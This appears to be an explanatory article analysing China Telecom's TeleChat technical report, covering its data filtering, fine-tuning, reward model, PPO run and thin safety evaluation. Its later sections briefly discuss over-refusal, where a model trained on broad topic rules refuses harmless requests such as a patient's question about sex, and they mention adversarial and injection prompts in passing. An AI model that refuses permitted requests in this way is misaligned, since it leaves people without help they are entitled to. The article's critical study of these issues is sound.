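# China Telecom's TeleChat Technical Report of January 2024

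## What is the TeleChat report, and what was released with it?

TeleChat is a family of large language models for Chinese and English from China Telecom, a state-owned telecoms operator. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it is given. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. *TeleChat Technical Report* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is the main public account of the family. It describes models with 3, 7 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and gives results on standard tests for the 7-billion model, or 7B. China Telecom released chat versions of the two larger models for anyone to download.

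The report is of interest mostly because of its publisher. China Telecom's main business is running networks, but IEEE ComSoc's *China Telecom’s 2025 priorities* (2024) reported that by late 2024 its executives counted AI among their priorities for the handsets it sells. Wang and colleagues drew text from a "vast data repository accumulated by China Telecom over the past decades". They also outlined what they did to keep harmful material out of the training data and harmful answers out of the models, so the report can be read as a safety document, although that was not its main purpose.

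### Company and institute

The report's title page lists 36 names with chinatelecom.cn addresses but no institution. Two other documents each name a different one. The README for the downloadable models, Tele-AI's *星辰语义大模型-TeleChat* (2024), credits a company, China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology Co. A shorter paper, *TeleChat*, followed in August 2024 at SIGHAN-10, a workshop on Chinese language processing. In it, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) give their affiliation as the Institute of Artificial Intelligence (TeleAI) of China Telecom Corp Ltd.

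These two bodies appear to share one team, since eleven of the workshop paper's twelve authors also signed the report. According to Meta-Guide's *China Telecom's Digital Human Empire*, a secondary source whose dates should be treated with some caution, China Telecom showed the first TeleChat in July 2023, founded the company that November with a registered capital of three billion yuan, and formally unveiled the institute only at the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. If those dates are right, the company was about two months old when the report came out and the institute had not yet been formally unveiled, which would explain the bare title page.

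The two also share a scientific head, Li Xuelong. Li is in charge of science at the company, according to Meta-Guide, and is president of the institute, according to a notice of a research agreement with a shipbuilding centre, *中国船舶科学研究中心与TeleAI签署战略合作协议*. This is almost certainly the Xuelong Li in the report's list of authors. Four state-backed investors bought shares in the company in its first funding round, according to Wallstreetcn's *The first central enterprise AI unicorn emerges* (2026).

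### How a chat model comes about

TeleChat went through the stages that were usual for chat models at the time. In pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. The probability that it gives to a whole text x of T tokens is the product

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

and training adjusts the parameters so as to raise this probability over the whole body of text. (The report and the workshop paper both print a sum here, which must be a slip: it is the logarithms of the probabilities that add up.) The outcome is a base model. It writes fluently, but it has had no specific training in answering a question, or in declining to.

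Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example conversations with good answers. China Telecom's annotators produced more than 100,000 of these examples. The error is computed only on the answers, so the model learns to reply to users rather than to write like them.

Before reinforcement learning, people judge several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their judgements to score any answer. The chat model then writes its own answers, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The TeleChat team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each adjustment small. Safety was one of the annotators' criteria both in fine-tuning and in judging answers.

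TeleChat has open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and train them further. The term does not cover what the licence allows.

### Aims, scale and test results

Wang and colleagues complained that the makers of other Chinese-focused models, such as Qwen, Baichuan 2, InternLM and Skywork, explained pretraining in detail but often left out what went into the fine-tuning data, how they joined multi-turn dialogues together and what they did to improve conversation. The TeleChat team wanted to disclose these details.

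The team sampled conversations from each domain according to a weight for its importance, but the report does not give these weights. It gives more detail on noisy embedding fine-tuning (NEFTune), a technique that adds random noise to the numerical form of the input so that the model fits the details of a small dataset less closely. Each noise value lies between −1 and 1 before it is scaled by α/√(Ld), where L is the length of the text, d is the size of the vector that stands for each token, and α is a setting to tune. With limited data, human evaluators preferred the 7B model trained with noise in 55% of comparisons. This advantage disappeared with the full dataset, where they preferred it in 48%.

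The team also describes how it extended the length of text the model can handle. It fine-tuned the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, moved to 16,384 for the last quarter of the steps, and rescaled the model's position signals and attention for even longer inputs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 448 to under 8 at about 98,000 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, however, it rose from 4.7 to 8.0, an increase the team reports but does not comment on.

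Training took one month, including downtime, on 640 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). The pretraining data was 45% Chinese text, 35% English text, 11% computer code and 9% mathematics. Web pages were the largest type of source, at 22% of the data. Chat data made up 13%, as did reports and other documents.

The 7B chat model did well for its size on Chinese exam questions and poorly at programming. On C-Eval, a Chinese test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 63.1, against 59.3 for Alibaba's Qwen-7B-chat and 31.9 for Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it scored 14.6, against 26.2 for Qwen-7B-chat and 61 for ChatGLM3-6B. The report's tables are a better guide to the results than its prose. Wang and colleagues write that the model outperforms the baselines on all three of their language comprehension tests, but their table shows it ahead on only one,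 a test of choosing the right Chinese idiom.

### What China Telecom released

The dates below come from the model page, except the date the 7B weights were replaced, which comes from the commit log of *telechat-7B*, Tele-AI's download page for that model.

- 10 January 2024: the 7B chat model, with compressed versions that need less memory
- 11 January: TeleChat-PTD, a sample of the pretraining text
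- 23 January: new weights for the 7B model
- 20 March: the 12B chat model, again with compressed versions
- 16 May: an improved 12B chat model, TeleChat-12B-V2
- 28 June: a 1B chat model, a size that the report does not mention

TeleChat-PTD has about 270 million text entries, all in Chinese and mostly from web pages, books and official media. It takes up around 1 TB, or 480 GB compressed. In their workshop paper, Wang and colleagues put it at over 160 billion tokens and said they believed it was the largest open Chinese pretraining corpus at the time. That would be about a sixth of the trillion tokens that the report gives for the 7B model, and the dataset has none of the English text. The download page, Tele-AI's *TeleChat-PTD*, carries both the same community licence as the models and an Apache 2.0 label.

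The report's introduction lists the release of "a suite of pretrained and fine-tuned" models in all three sizes among its contributions, but the abstract lists only the fine-tuned 7B and 12B models, code and part of the data for release. The actual release matches the abstract. Tele-AI's model page does not offer a 3B model, any base models, the reward model or the annotators' conversations, and the workshop paper omits the 3B model altogether. Outsiders can test how the chat models behave, but without the base models they cannot measure how much of that behaviour came from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

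### Where the documents disagree

The report has two versions on the preprint server arXiv, dated 8 January and 2 April 2024. The arXiv record lists the authors in a different order, as He, Wang and colleagues (2024), *TeleChat Technical Report*. Both versions are 23,706 KB, which suggests a light revision. The larger conflicts are between the report, the model page and the workshop paper.

| | Report by Wang and colleagues | Model page by Tele-AI | Workshop paper by Wang and colleagues |
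|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2024, revised April | latest entry June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Model sizes | 3B, 7B, 12B | 1B, 7B, 12B | 7B, 12B |
| Pretraining tokens, 7B | 1.0 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Pretraining tokens, 12B | 1.2 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Fine-tuning steps | 4,000 | none given | 40,000 |
| Full fine-tuning dataset | 4,000,000 samples | none given | 40,000 samples |
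| MMLU score, 7B | 54.4 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| MMLU score, 12B | none given | 73.3 | 73.3 |

By a rough calculation, the report's token counts fit its description of the hardware better than the higher counts on the model page. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the report gives a peak speed of 180 trillion operations a second for each GPU. At that speed, 640 GPUs would need about 13 days to train both the 7B and 12B models on the report's token counts, and about 28 days on the model page's. Actual training would take longer, since no cluster runs at its peak throughout, and the month given in the report includes downtime. The higher counts may belong to longer or later training runs. Another hint of this is that Tele-AI describes a method for the 12B model that is missing from the report. The team regularly checked how well the model was learning each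 dataset and gave more weight to the difficult ones. Yet the workshop paper, published five months after the 12B release, still has the report's counts.

The fine-tuning figures are harder to excuse, because the team had set out to disclose its fine-tuning. Each step used about 8 million tokens. The workshop paper's 40,000 steps and 40,000 samples would therefore mean 8 million tokens per sample, with the model reading each conversation thousands of times. The report's figures give about 8,000 tokens per sample, or a handful of passes, which is much more believable. But they imply that most of the four million samples came from somewhere other than the roughly 100,000 that the annotators wrote, and the report does not explain where.

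The log lists an update to the 7B weights on 23 January, with no reason given. The scores on the model page differ from the report's on MMLU, an English knowledge test (60.5 against 54.4), and on HumanEval (20.1 against 14.6), with smaller differences on C-Eval and on a test of college entrance questions. The new weights may explain these differences, but so may the testing methods. Tele-AI notes that it ran MMLU and C-Eval with its own scripts, whereas the report's results came from the methods of OpenCompass, a public evaluation platform. Several other scores, including those on both mathematics tests, are the same to the decimal, which would be unlikely if the team had rerun those tests on new weights, so perhaps it repeated only some of the tests. We therefore can't tell from the scores what changed on 23 January, or by how much, and it remains uncertain whether the model that people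 download is the one whose training, including safety training, and results the report describes.

### Later models

By the end of 2025 the series had reached TeleChat3, whose models range from 105 billion to trillions of parameters. They are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The institute's researchers trained them on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips instead of Nvidia's, according to Cryptopolitan's *China Telecom touts country-first AI models based on MoE architecture* (2026).

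The name has since changed from TeleChat to Xing 4. A technical report of November 2026, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), covers the move, with an emphasis on Chinese chips and on agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps. LLM Reference's *China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (2026), a third-party catalogue, lists a 29-billion-parameter Xing4.0 from September and Xing4.1-Preview from 25 November, both as open models. China Telecom formally launched Xing4.1-Preview on 4 December 2026 as a model for programming and long agent tasks, according to DoNews' *星辰大模型Xing4.1-Preview正式发布 以技术创新推动国产AI普惠应用*. The model has 285 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 8,192 Ascend processors, according to 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). That article credits the model to a laboratory of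 the AI company, while the catalogue lists it under the institute.

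## How does the report say the models were made safe?

Wang and colleagues mention safety at every stage of training they describe. Before pretraining, the team removed violent, politically sensitive and other unwanted text, a step it calls security filtering. It also gave its annotators a rule for sensitive topics and made safety one of the criteria for judging the answers used to train the reward model. The descriptions are brief, with three sentences on security filtering.

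### Filtering the pretraining text

The team cleaned the raw text in four steps. It first used simple rules to remove texts that were very short, oddly punctuated or in languages other than Chinese and English. It then removed duplicates, including a lot of repeated advertising. Next, a small statistical model scored each paragraph by how closely it resembled a collection of good writing. The last step, security filtering, used several classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) to find "inappropriate, violent, and politically sensitive content", which the team deleted. The workshop paper's list has pornography and advertising instead of "inappropriate" content.

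Wang and colleagues write that they prioritized "high recall and low precision". Recall is the share of bad texts that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are bad. Low precision is usually an unwanted side effect of flagging anything doubtful.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 documents are bad. The filter flags 95 documents, of which 19 are bad and 76 are harmless, so its recall is 19/20, or 95%, and its precision is 19/95, or 20%. Removing the flagged documents leaves 905, only one of which is bad. This reduces the share of bad documents from 2% to about 0.1%, but also discards about 8% of the harmless documents.

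The team had more text than it needed. It had collected data "on a petabyte scale", and, judging by the size of the released sample, the trillion tokens for the 7B model would fill only about six terabytes, less than a hundredth of a petabyte. The kind of harmless text that the security filter removed matters more than the amount. Classifiers tend to confuse texts that share a vocabulary, so the harmless documents lost were probably news reports, histories, court rulings and medical texts that deal with violence, sex or politics. A model trained on the remainder may know less about these subjects, which take some knowledge to answer carefully. When the team scored paragraphs for quality, it expected the scoring model to reject some niche and specialised writing by mistake, so it used the lowest-scoring third less often instead of throwing it away. The report mentions no such allowance for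 security filtering.

The report's second reason for filtering so broadly is that the filter finds many negative examples "that can be used for reinforcement learning". Its account of reinforcement learning never returns to this. The prompts described there come from annotators and internal user tests, and the answers come from TeleChat models, so it is hard to see where deleted web pages would fit in. The filter's low precision would also make these pages poor negative examples. In the invented case above, four out of five flagged documents are harmless, and a model trained to avoid them all would learn to avoid a lot of ordinary text.

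China Telecom has not disclosed the filter's actual recall and precision, how much text it removed, how the classifiers were trained, or what "politically sensitive" means. Outsiders can search the released sample for bad documents the filter missed, but they cannot examine what the team removed.

The TeleChat Technical Report gives even less detail about privacy. The team used "obfuscation techniques" on personal data, which could mean masking phone numbers, replacing names or something else. The pretraining text included chat data and material shared on social platforms, but Wang and colleagues do not say whose conversations these were.

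The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also has some protection against injection attacks. This is presumably meant to stop users from typing the hidden markers that separate their turns from the model's. Neither the report nor the workshop paper explains how the protection works.

### The annotators' conversations

For supervised fine-tuning, China Telecom used its own annotators and outside contractors, all native Chinese speakers, with backgrounds in fields such as computer science, law and Chinese literature. Candidates went through training and a trial round, after which the team kept only the best candidates and discarded the trial work.

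According to Wang and colleagues, annotators had instructions to put helpfulness first in general, but to put safety first and avoid harmful content on sensitive topics "such as politics, violence, and pornography". This is the most concrete safety rule in the report. It depends on the topic of a question, not on what the user wants to do with the answer. A student writing an essay about a war and a person planning an assault both ask about violence, and the rule as stated applies equally to both. It is also unclear what putting safety first meant in practice. An annotator might have written a refusal, a warning followed by general information, or a full answer in careful language, and each would train a model to behave quite differently. On politics, it is unclear whether a safe answer meant one that harms nobody or one that causes the company no trouble.

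The annotators probably covered more than the three topics named, because the report introduces the list with "such as" and one of its sample safety answers is about drugs.

Reviewers and algorithm engineers then checked the conversations in two stages. They assessed fluency, helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and criteria specific to each field, and threw out any sample that they agreed had failed on any of these. This standard was stricter than the annotators' instructions because harmlessness applied to every sample, whatever its topic. Wang and colleagues do not report how many samples failed, or how often they failed for being harmful.

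The text does not give the number or share of samples that dealt with safety. Its list of domains includes general questions, creative writing, translation, code and mathematics, and ends with "and more", but does not mention safety. An appendix charts the 30 largest of over 100 categories, leaving more than 70 unnamed. The sampling weights are also unpublished, so even a count of the safety samples would not show how much the model learned from them.

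The report has a larger gap, since it describes no comparable safety rule or review for the samples its annotators didn't write. By its figures, they wrote only about one in 40 of the samples in the full fine-tuning dataset. The appendix partly explains where the rest came from. The team wrote an output template for each category and expanded the samples "through manual augmentation". But a fortyfold expansion by hand is hard to believe. If much of the expansion came from templates, the model's safe answers may well follow a few stock patterns.

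The workshop paper doesn't help, because its figures conflict with each other. It repeats that the annotators produced over 100,000 samples, yet it puts the entire dataset at 40,000. The two documents also differ tenfold in training steps. The report lists two phases of 3,000 and 1,000 steps, while the workshop paper lists 30,000 and 10,000. The phases add up to the stated total in each document, so a single misplaced zero can't explain the difference. Someone must have changed all these numbers together or copied them from different runs. The report's figures are more plausible, for the reasons given earlier, but nobody outside the company can tell how many times the model saw an example of a safe answer.

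The workshop paper also leaves out the instruction to put safety first on sensitive topics, the two-stage review and the remark about recall and precision. It is shorter, so the team may have cut these passages for space, but someone who read only that paper would not learn that the annotators had any safety rule.

### How the reward model learned to score answers

The report says reinforcement learning was meant to make the model's outputs "consistent with safety and norms". The team gathered prompts from annotators and internal user tests and sorted them into 300 categories. Within each category, it converted the prompts into vectors representing their meaning and grouped similar ones. For the reward model, it chose the prompt closest to the centre of each group and some others at random. It kept the rest for reinforcement learning.

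This is a sensible way to cover many subjects with few prompts, but it favours typical ones. Attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer are often long, strangely worded or disguised as something else, so they would tend to lie far from the centre of any group. The random picks would include some of them, provided that the collection contained them. By contrast, Meta's Llama 2 team, whose method China Telecom partly copied, told its safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke unsafe answers (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*).

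TeleChat models from different stages of training generated the answers, and annotators labelled each one good, medium or bad. The criteria included safety, factuality, fluency and "normality". If two answers to the same prompt got different labels, they formed a pair of a better and a worse answer. The team chose to label answers one at a time because this is easier than ranking them.

From these pairs the reward model learned to give the better answer a higher score. For this the team used the margin loss from Llama 2, a measure of error that training tries to reduce:

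loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse − m)

Here r_better and r_worse are the scores of the two answers, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is larger for pairs whose labels are further apart, so the reward model is trained to score a good answer further above a bad one than above a medium one.

Suppose the better answer scores 1 point higher. If the labels are good and bad, the margin is 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If they are good and medium, the margin is 1/3 and the loss is −log σ(2/3), or 0.41. To bring the loss for the good and bad pair down to 0.41, training would have to widen the score gap from 1 to about 1.67.

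The table adds the loss at a gap of 1 to the figures that Wang and colleagues give for each type of pair.

| Labels in the pair | Share of training pairs | Margin | Loss at a gap of 1 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good and bad | 18.2% | 1 | 0.69 | 70.1% |
| medium and bad | 21.1% | 2/3 | 0.54 | 66.0% |
| good and medium | 65.7% | 1/3 | 0.41 | 86.4% |

The margins probably matter little. They match the smaller of two sets that Touvron and colleagues tried, and in Meta's tests that set raised the average accuracy of a helpfulness reward model only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

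### One label for safety and fluency

The choice of a single label matters more for safety. If a user asks how to make a weapon at home, one answer might give clear, correct instructions and another might refuse in garbled Chinese. If the annotator labels both bad, they do not form a pair, and the reward model learns nothing about which is worse. If the refusal is labeled medium, they do form a pair, but a harmless answer with a wrong date could also be labeled bad. The loss would be the same for the harmless answer as for the weapon instructions, because the reward model is given only which answer was better and by how many steps.

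Reinforcement learning then uses a single score that combines all the criteria. A somewhat unsafe answer can still score well if it is fluent and well informed, unless the annotators consistently let safety override the other criteria. Wang and colleagues do not mention such a rule for the labels. Their rule about sensitive topics appears only in the description of the fine-tuning conversations.

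Meta's team knew of this problem and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, reasoning that the two aims sometimes conflict. The results partly support this. On Meta's safety test, the safety model picked the better answer in 64.5% of pairs, only slightly more than the helpfulness model's 62.8%. The gap was wider on the helpfulness test, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%. Meta's annotators also recorded separately whether each answer was safe. When the team added a loss term that used these labels, the safety model caught 90.4% of unsafe answers, up from 73.0%.

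The TeleChat team could not have done the same, at least with the labels it describes, because those labels do not record whether an answer is safe. The team writes that it used "the same training objectives as LLaMA2", but the margin is the only part of Meta's method that it mentions.

### Accuracy figures that run the wrong way

The reported shares of the three types of answer pair used for the reward model add up to 105%, so at least one must be a misprint. The accuracy figures are stranger. The reward model got only 70.1% of pairs of good and bad answers right, against 86.4% for good and medium, although good and bad answers should be the easiest to tell apart. Guessing would get 50%. Meta's safety model showed the expected pattern. It was right in 94.3% of pairs where annotators had found one answer significantly better, and in 55.3% where they had found hardly any difference.

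The simplest explanation is that the figures are in the wrong columns. The order would make sense if 86.4% belonged to the good and bad pairs and 70.1% to the good and medium ones. But the workshop paper, which appeared seven months after the report's first version, has the same table with the same 105%, so the team either missed a mistake or did not think there was one.

If the accuracy figures are correct, they are bad news for safety. In three out of ten pairs of a good and a bad answer, the reward model gave the bad one the higher score, and reinforcement learning would have pushed the chat model towards it. The reward model might have learned to tell good answers from medium ones because it saw so many such pairs, and the difference between them may have been mostly style and completeness. Bad answers could include ones that were fluent and detailed but false or dangerous, and a reward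 model that relied on style would score many of these too highly. A small test set could also have produced an odd result by chance, but Wang and colleagues give neither its size nor a separate accuracy for safety.

Judging by the shares, roughly one answer in eight was bad if every prompt had the same mix of labels (11% to 14%, depending on which share is the misprint). Some of these were presumably bad for reasons unrelated to safety, so the reward model may have been trained on rather few unsafe answers.

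### The reinforcement learning run

PPO works with four models. Two of them are the reward model and the actor, which is the chat model under training. The critic estimates what score to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than usual. The reference model is a fixed copy of the chat model from before this stage, and it serves to keep the actor from drifting too far. In the usual form of the method, the actor receives

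r(x, y) − β · log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x))

for an answer y to a prompt x, where r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the actor gives to the answer, and p₀ is the probability under the reference model. On average, the second term measures how far the actor has moved, a quantity known as the KL divergence. The team set its coefficient β to 0.1. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start then loses 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 points.

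The penalty helps prevent a flawed reward model from undoing the caution the model learned in fine-tuning, but it also makes unsafe habits from fine-tuning harder to remove. Wang and colleagues trained the critic alone for 50 steps, rescaled the rewards using a moving average, and obtained their chat model after 400 steps. They do not say how many prompts went into each step, so the training could have used several thousand answers or a few hundred thousand.

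The TeleChat Technical Report describes one run of reinforcement learning with one reward model. Meta did several rounds and collected new human judgements every week because, as Touvron and colleagues explain, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the chat model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The TeleChat team reduced this risk by collecting answers from models at different stages of training, and 400 steps may have been too few for the chat model's answers to change much. But the report doesn't compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell whether this stage made TeleChat safer, or by how much.

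### A different recipe by 2025

The team dropped much of this method for its next models. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) lists safety among the types of fine-tuning data, which the TeleChat report's own list did not. Most of the answers in the new data came from other language models. The team checked these answers against a database of sensitive keywords and passed any that matched to human annotators. As before, the team screened for warning signs first and left finer judgement for later, but this time people saw the flagged text before the team decided what to do with it.

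For general preferences, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) replaced PPO and its separate reward model. DPO trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The team made these pairs more distinct than in the first TeleChat, where good and medium answers made up most of the pairs. A language model scored answers to open-ended questions on a scale of 0 to 10, and the preferred answer needed at least 8 points and a lead of at least 2.

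Open-ended answers were scored on usefulness, adherence to instructions, integrity and accuracy. Safety, the first criterion listed in 2024, was no longer included, unless "integrity" was meant to cover it. The remaining reinforcement learning was for mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Safe behaviour in the newer models therefore seems to depend mainly on the fine-tuning data, and Wang and colleagues again do not say in the text how many safety examples it contained.

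## What evidence of safety does the report give?

The only direct evidence of safe behaviour in the TeleChat Technical Report is a pair of sample answers in an appendix. The report contains no safety benchmark. Wang and colleagues ran the 7B chat model on eleven standard tests of exams, language understanding, mathematics and programming, but none measures how often the model refuses harmful requests or writes harmful text. The workshop paper, published seven months later, gives a safety score, but only for the 12B model.

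### Two sample answers

In the first example, a user wants to buy drugs that bring pleasure. TeleChat replies that as an AI language model it can't give specific medical advice, and tells the user to follow a doctor's guidance and learn about side effects. The reply is safe in that it reveals no harmful information. But the Chinese word in the prompt, 药物, usually means medicine, so the user could be looking for illegal drugs or could be depressed and hoping for antidepressants. The reply addresses neither possibility and would suit almost any question about medicine.

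In the second example, a user complains that a child upstairs runs around in the middle of the night, and wants to go up and hit him. TeleChat first rejects physical violence against anyone. It then suggests talking to family or roommates, speaking to anyone else who is at home, installing surveillance cameras to monitor the whole area if the housing complex has an entry system, and staying calm. The refusal is clear, which matters most, but the rest is poor advice. Cameras would not reduce the noise and would record the neighbours, and the model never plainly suggests talking to the child's parents.

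Both answers use the phrase "As an AI language model", which would fit the suspicion that much of the fine-tuning data came from templates. But TeleChat could also have learned the phrase from text written by other chatbots, since ChatGPT used it very often at the time, and two answers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The report's two example prompts are too few to show much about safety. They show that some TeleChat model, of unstated size, can turn down a plainly worded request. A model that failed half of all such prompts would still pass two random ones a quarter of the time, and these two were presumably not random, since developers choose the examples they print. Wang and colleagues don't mention how many prompts they tried or whether these were the model's first answers. Neither prompt concerns politics or pornography, two of the three topics on which the annotators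 had to put safety first.

### The knowledge-graph test

The report includes one more experiment related to trustworthiness, though it covers only factual accuracy. The team tried to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to write fluent but false statements. They used a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which labelled links join people, places and things.

The software looks for entries in the graph whose names share strings of characters or words with the user's question. From each of these it takes a random walk, following links for a set number of steps. It ranks the resulting paths by relevance to the question and adds the best ones to the prompt, which gives the language model relevant facts without changing the model itself. For a question about the birthplace of the author of *Red Sorghum*, for example, a useful path would run from the novel to Mo Yan and from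 there to Gaomi.

On a question-answering task from a 2020 Chinese conference on knowledge graphs, TeleChat's accuracy was 0.19 without the knowledge graph and 0.69 with the ten best paths from it, which still left nearly a third of the answers wrong. The gain is large, but the task suits the method unusually well because it was designed for systems that look up answers in a graph. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of questions or say which graph they used. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who downloads the model, because China Telecom did not list the knowledge graph among the files for release. In a workshop paper, Tele-AI repeats the experiment and cautions that an incomplete or outdated graph may introduce errors of its own.

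Another appendix contains a hallucination. It compares answers from TeleChat models trained with and without added noise. An answer from the model trained without noise contains two false claims, that the basketball player Yao Ming founded the company NBA China after retiring and that he became its chairman. The team does not comment on the errors.

### The safety score of August 2024

For the workshop paper, the team tested TeleChat-12B and three other models on its own prompts, which it says were distinct from the training data. The prompts fell into three groups: general questions, safety and hallucination. GPT-4 judged the answers, then human labellers reviewed and revised its judgements. The team describes this review as blind, presumably meaning that the labellers didn't know which model had written each answer. The last column below is a simple average of the three published scores.

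| Model | General questions | Safety | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat-12B | 71.4 | 75.4 | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.3 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.4 | 70.7 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.1 | 71.9 | 40.2 | 57.1 |

TeleChat has the highest safety score, 1.5 points ahead of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. It comes second on hallucination, six points behind the top model. But the main text doesn't give the number of prompts, the scoring scale or a margin of error. It refers to a supplement for sample test questions, but the published PDF ends with the reference list, with no supplement.

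The meaning of 75.4 is unclear without the scale. If it is the percentage of safe answers, TeleChat failed on about one safety prompt in four, which would be a poor result unless the prompts were very hard. If it is an average grade, many good answers could mask a few dangerous ones.

The number of prompts matters just as much. Suppose there were 1,000 safety prompts and each answer either passed or failed. A model that passes about 75% of them has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in its score) of

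√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points. For the difference between two such models it is about 1.9 points. The 95% range for TeleChat's lead over GPT-3.5 would then run from roughly −2.3 to +5.3 points, so GPT-3.5 could easily be the safer of the two. A lead of 1.5 points would need about 6,500 prompts to stand out from chance. The lead over Baichuan2-7B would also be within the range of chance, and only the one over Qwen-14B would not.

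This calculation assumes that each model answered a separate sample of prompts. The models probably all answered the same prompts, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise. Even then, with 1,000 prompts, the lead over GPT-3.5 would be convincing only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 6% of them.

A safety score can depend on the scoring method as well as on chance. For *ChineseSafe*, a benchmark from a university in Shenzhen, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked models whether pieces of Chinese text were unsafe. They scored each model in two ways, by the answer it wrote and by which possible answer it gave the higher probability. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model got 76.8% right by the first method and 68.1% by the second. For a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, the figures were 65.3% and 40.4%. The researchers also repeated the tests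 on different random samples and published the variation, which the TeleChat team did not do.

The way TeleChat's answers were judged also raises doubts. The labellers worked from GPT-4's verdicts, and people who correct a judgement tend to stay close to it, even when they don't know which model wrote the answer. The TeleChat Technical Report doesn't say how many verdicts the labellers changed or who they were. If they came from the team that wrote the fine-tuning conversations, they would have tended to favour the style of answer that TeleChat had learned.

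According to the workshop paper's summary of the table, TeleChat-12B reaches 99.3% of GPT-3.5's performance. A simple average gives 100.3%, which puts TeleChat slightly ahead. A weighted average could produce 99.3%, for instance if hallucination prompts made up about 41% of the test and the other two groups split the rest equally. The published figure may also be a mistake.

The paper also states that TeleChat outperforms other open-source models "of similar sizes". One of the two open models in the table is Baichuan2-7B. Baichuan2-13B would have been a fairer comparison for a 12-billion-parameter model, and the team had included it in its table of standard benchmarks. The paper gives no safety score for TeleChat-7B. It is also unclear whether the team tested the original 12B model or the improved one that China Telecom had released in May.

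### What other developers had measured

The report compares TeleChat with Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 on exams and programming, and describes Llama 2's chat models as tuned for safety. The developers of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 had both published safety evaluations months earlier.

For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had three raters judge each answer to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, also tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The team checked for excessive caution too, and found that the model trained with the most safety data refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but 27% of harmless ones written to look risky. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chinese safety test of 70,000 prompts in seven categories, including sensitive topics, and compares the model's helpfulness and harmlessness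 before and after safety training.

These developers also tested their own models with prompts they chose themselves, so the scores deserve some suspicion. But readers can at least see how large the tests were and what they covered.

China Telecom already had public safety tests to choose from. In April 2023, *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* introduced a leaderboard and a public set of Chinese prompts covering eight kinds of safety problem and six kinds of instruction attack. Several other tests followed that year, including SafetyBench, which has over 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English.

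By the time of the workshop, there was also a safety benchmark from China Unicom, a rival state-owned operator. *CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) bases its categories on an official Chinese safety standard and contains 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 563 risky questions that a model should decline. About a fifth of the risky questions follow earlier conversation, which makes them harder to recognise. The benchmark sorts answers into four grades: a risky answer, a harmless answer that doesn't refuse, a plain refusal, and a refusal with responsible guidance. TeleChat's reply about the noisy child would probably get the top grade despite its advice about cameras, so a good score would not guarantee good advice. It would still show how often the model refuses, on which subjects, and whether it does worse in longer conversations.

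### What went untested

Neither the report nor the workshop paper gives a separate result for adversarial prompts. The workshop test may have included some, but its single safety score would not show how the model handled them. In both of the report's sample prompts, the user openly states what they want, and good behaviour on such prompts is weak evidence of how the model would respond to adversarial ones.

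The team did not report on over-refusal either, although its broad security filter and its rule for sensitive topics were reasons to test for it. A model trained this way might refuse to answer a patient's question about sex. A single safety score may not reveal this problem. In the *ChineseSafe* tests, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and GLM-4-9B-Chat judged about 70% and 71% of texts correctly, but Qwen wrongly flagged half of the safe texts, while GLM missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Judging a text is a different task from answering a request, but a chatbot can similarly refuse safe requests or answer unsafe ones.

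The TeleChat Technical Report includes no test of dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. This is probably a minor omission for the first TeleChat models, because a model that solves fewer than 15% of the short programming problems in HumanEval is unlikely to be of much use to a hacker. But low general ability is little evidence about whether the model might repeat dangerous information from its pretraining data.

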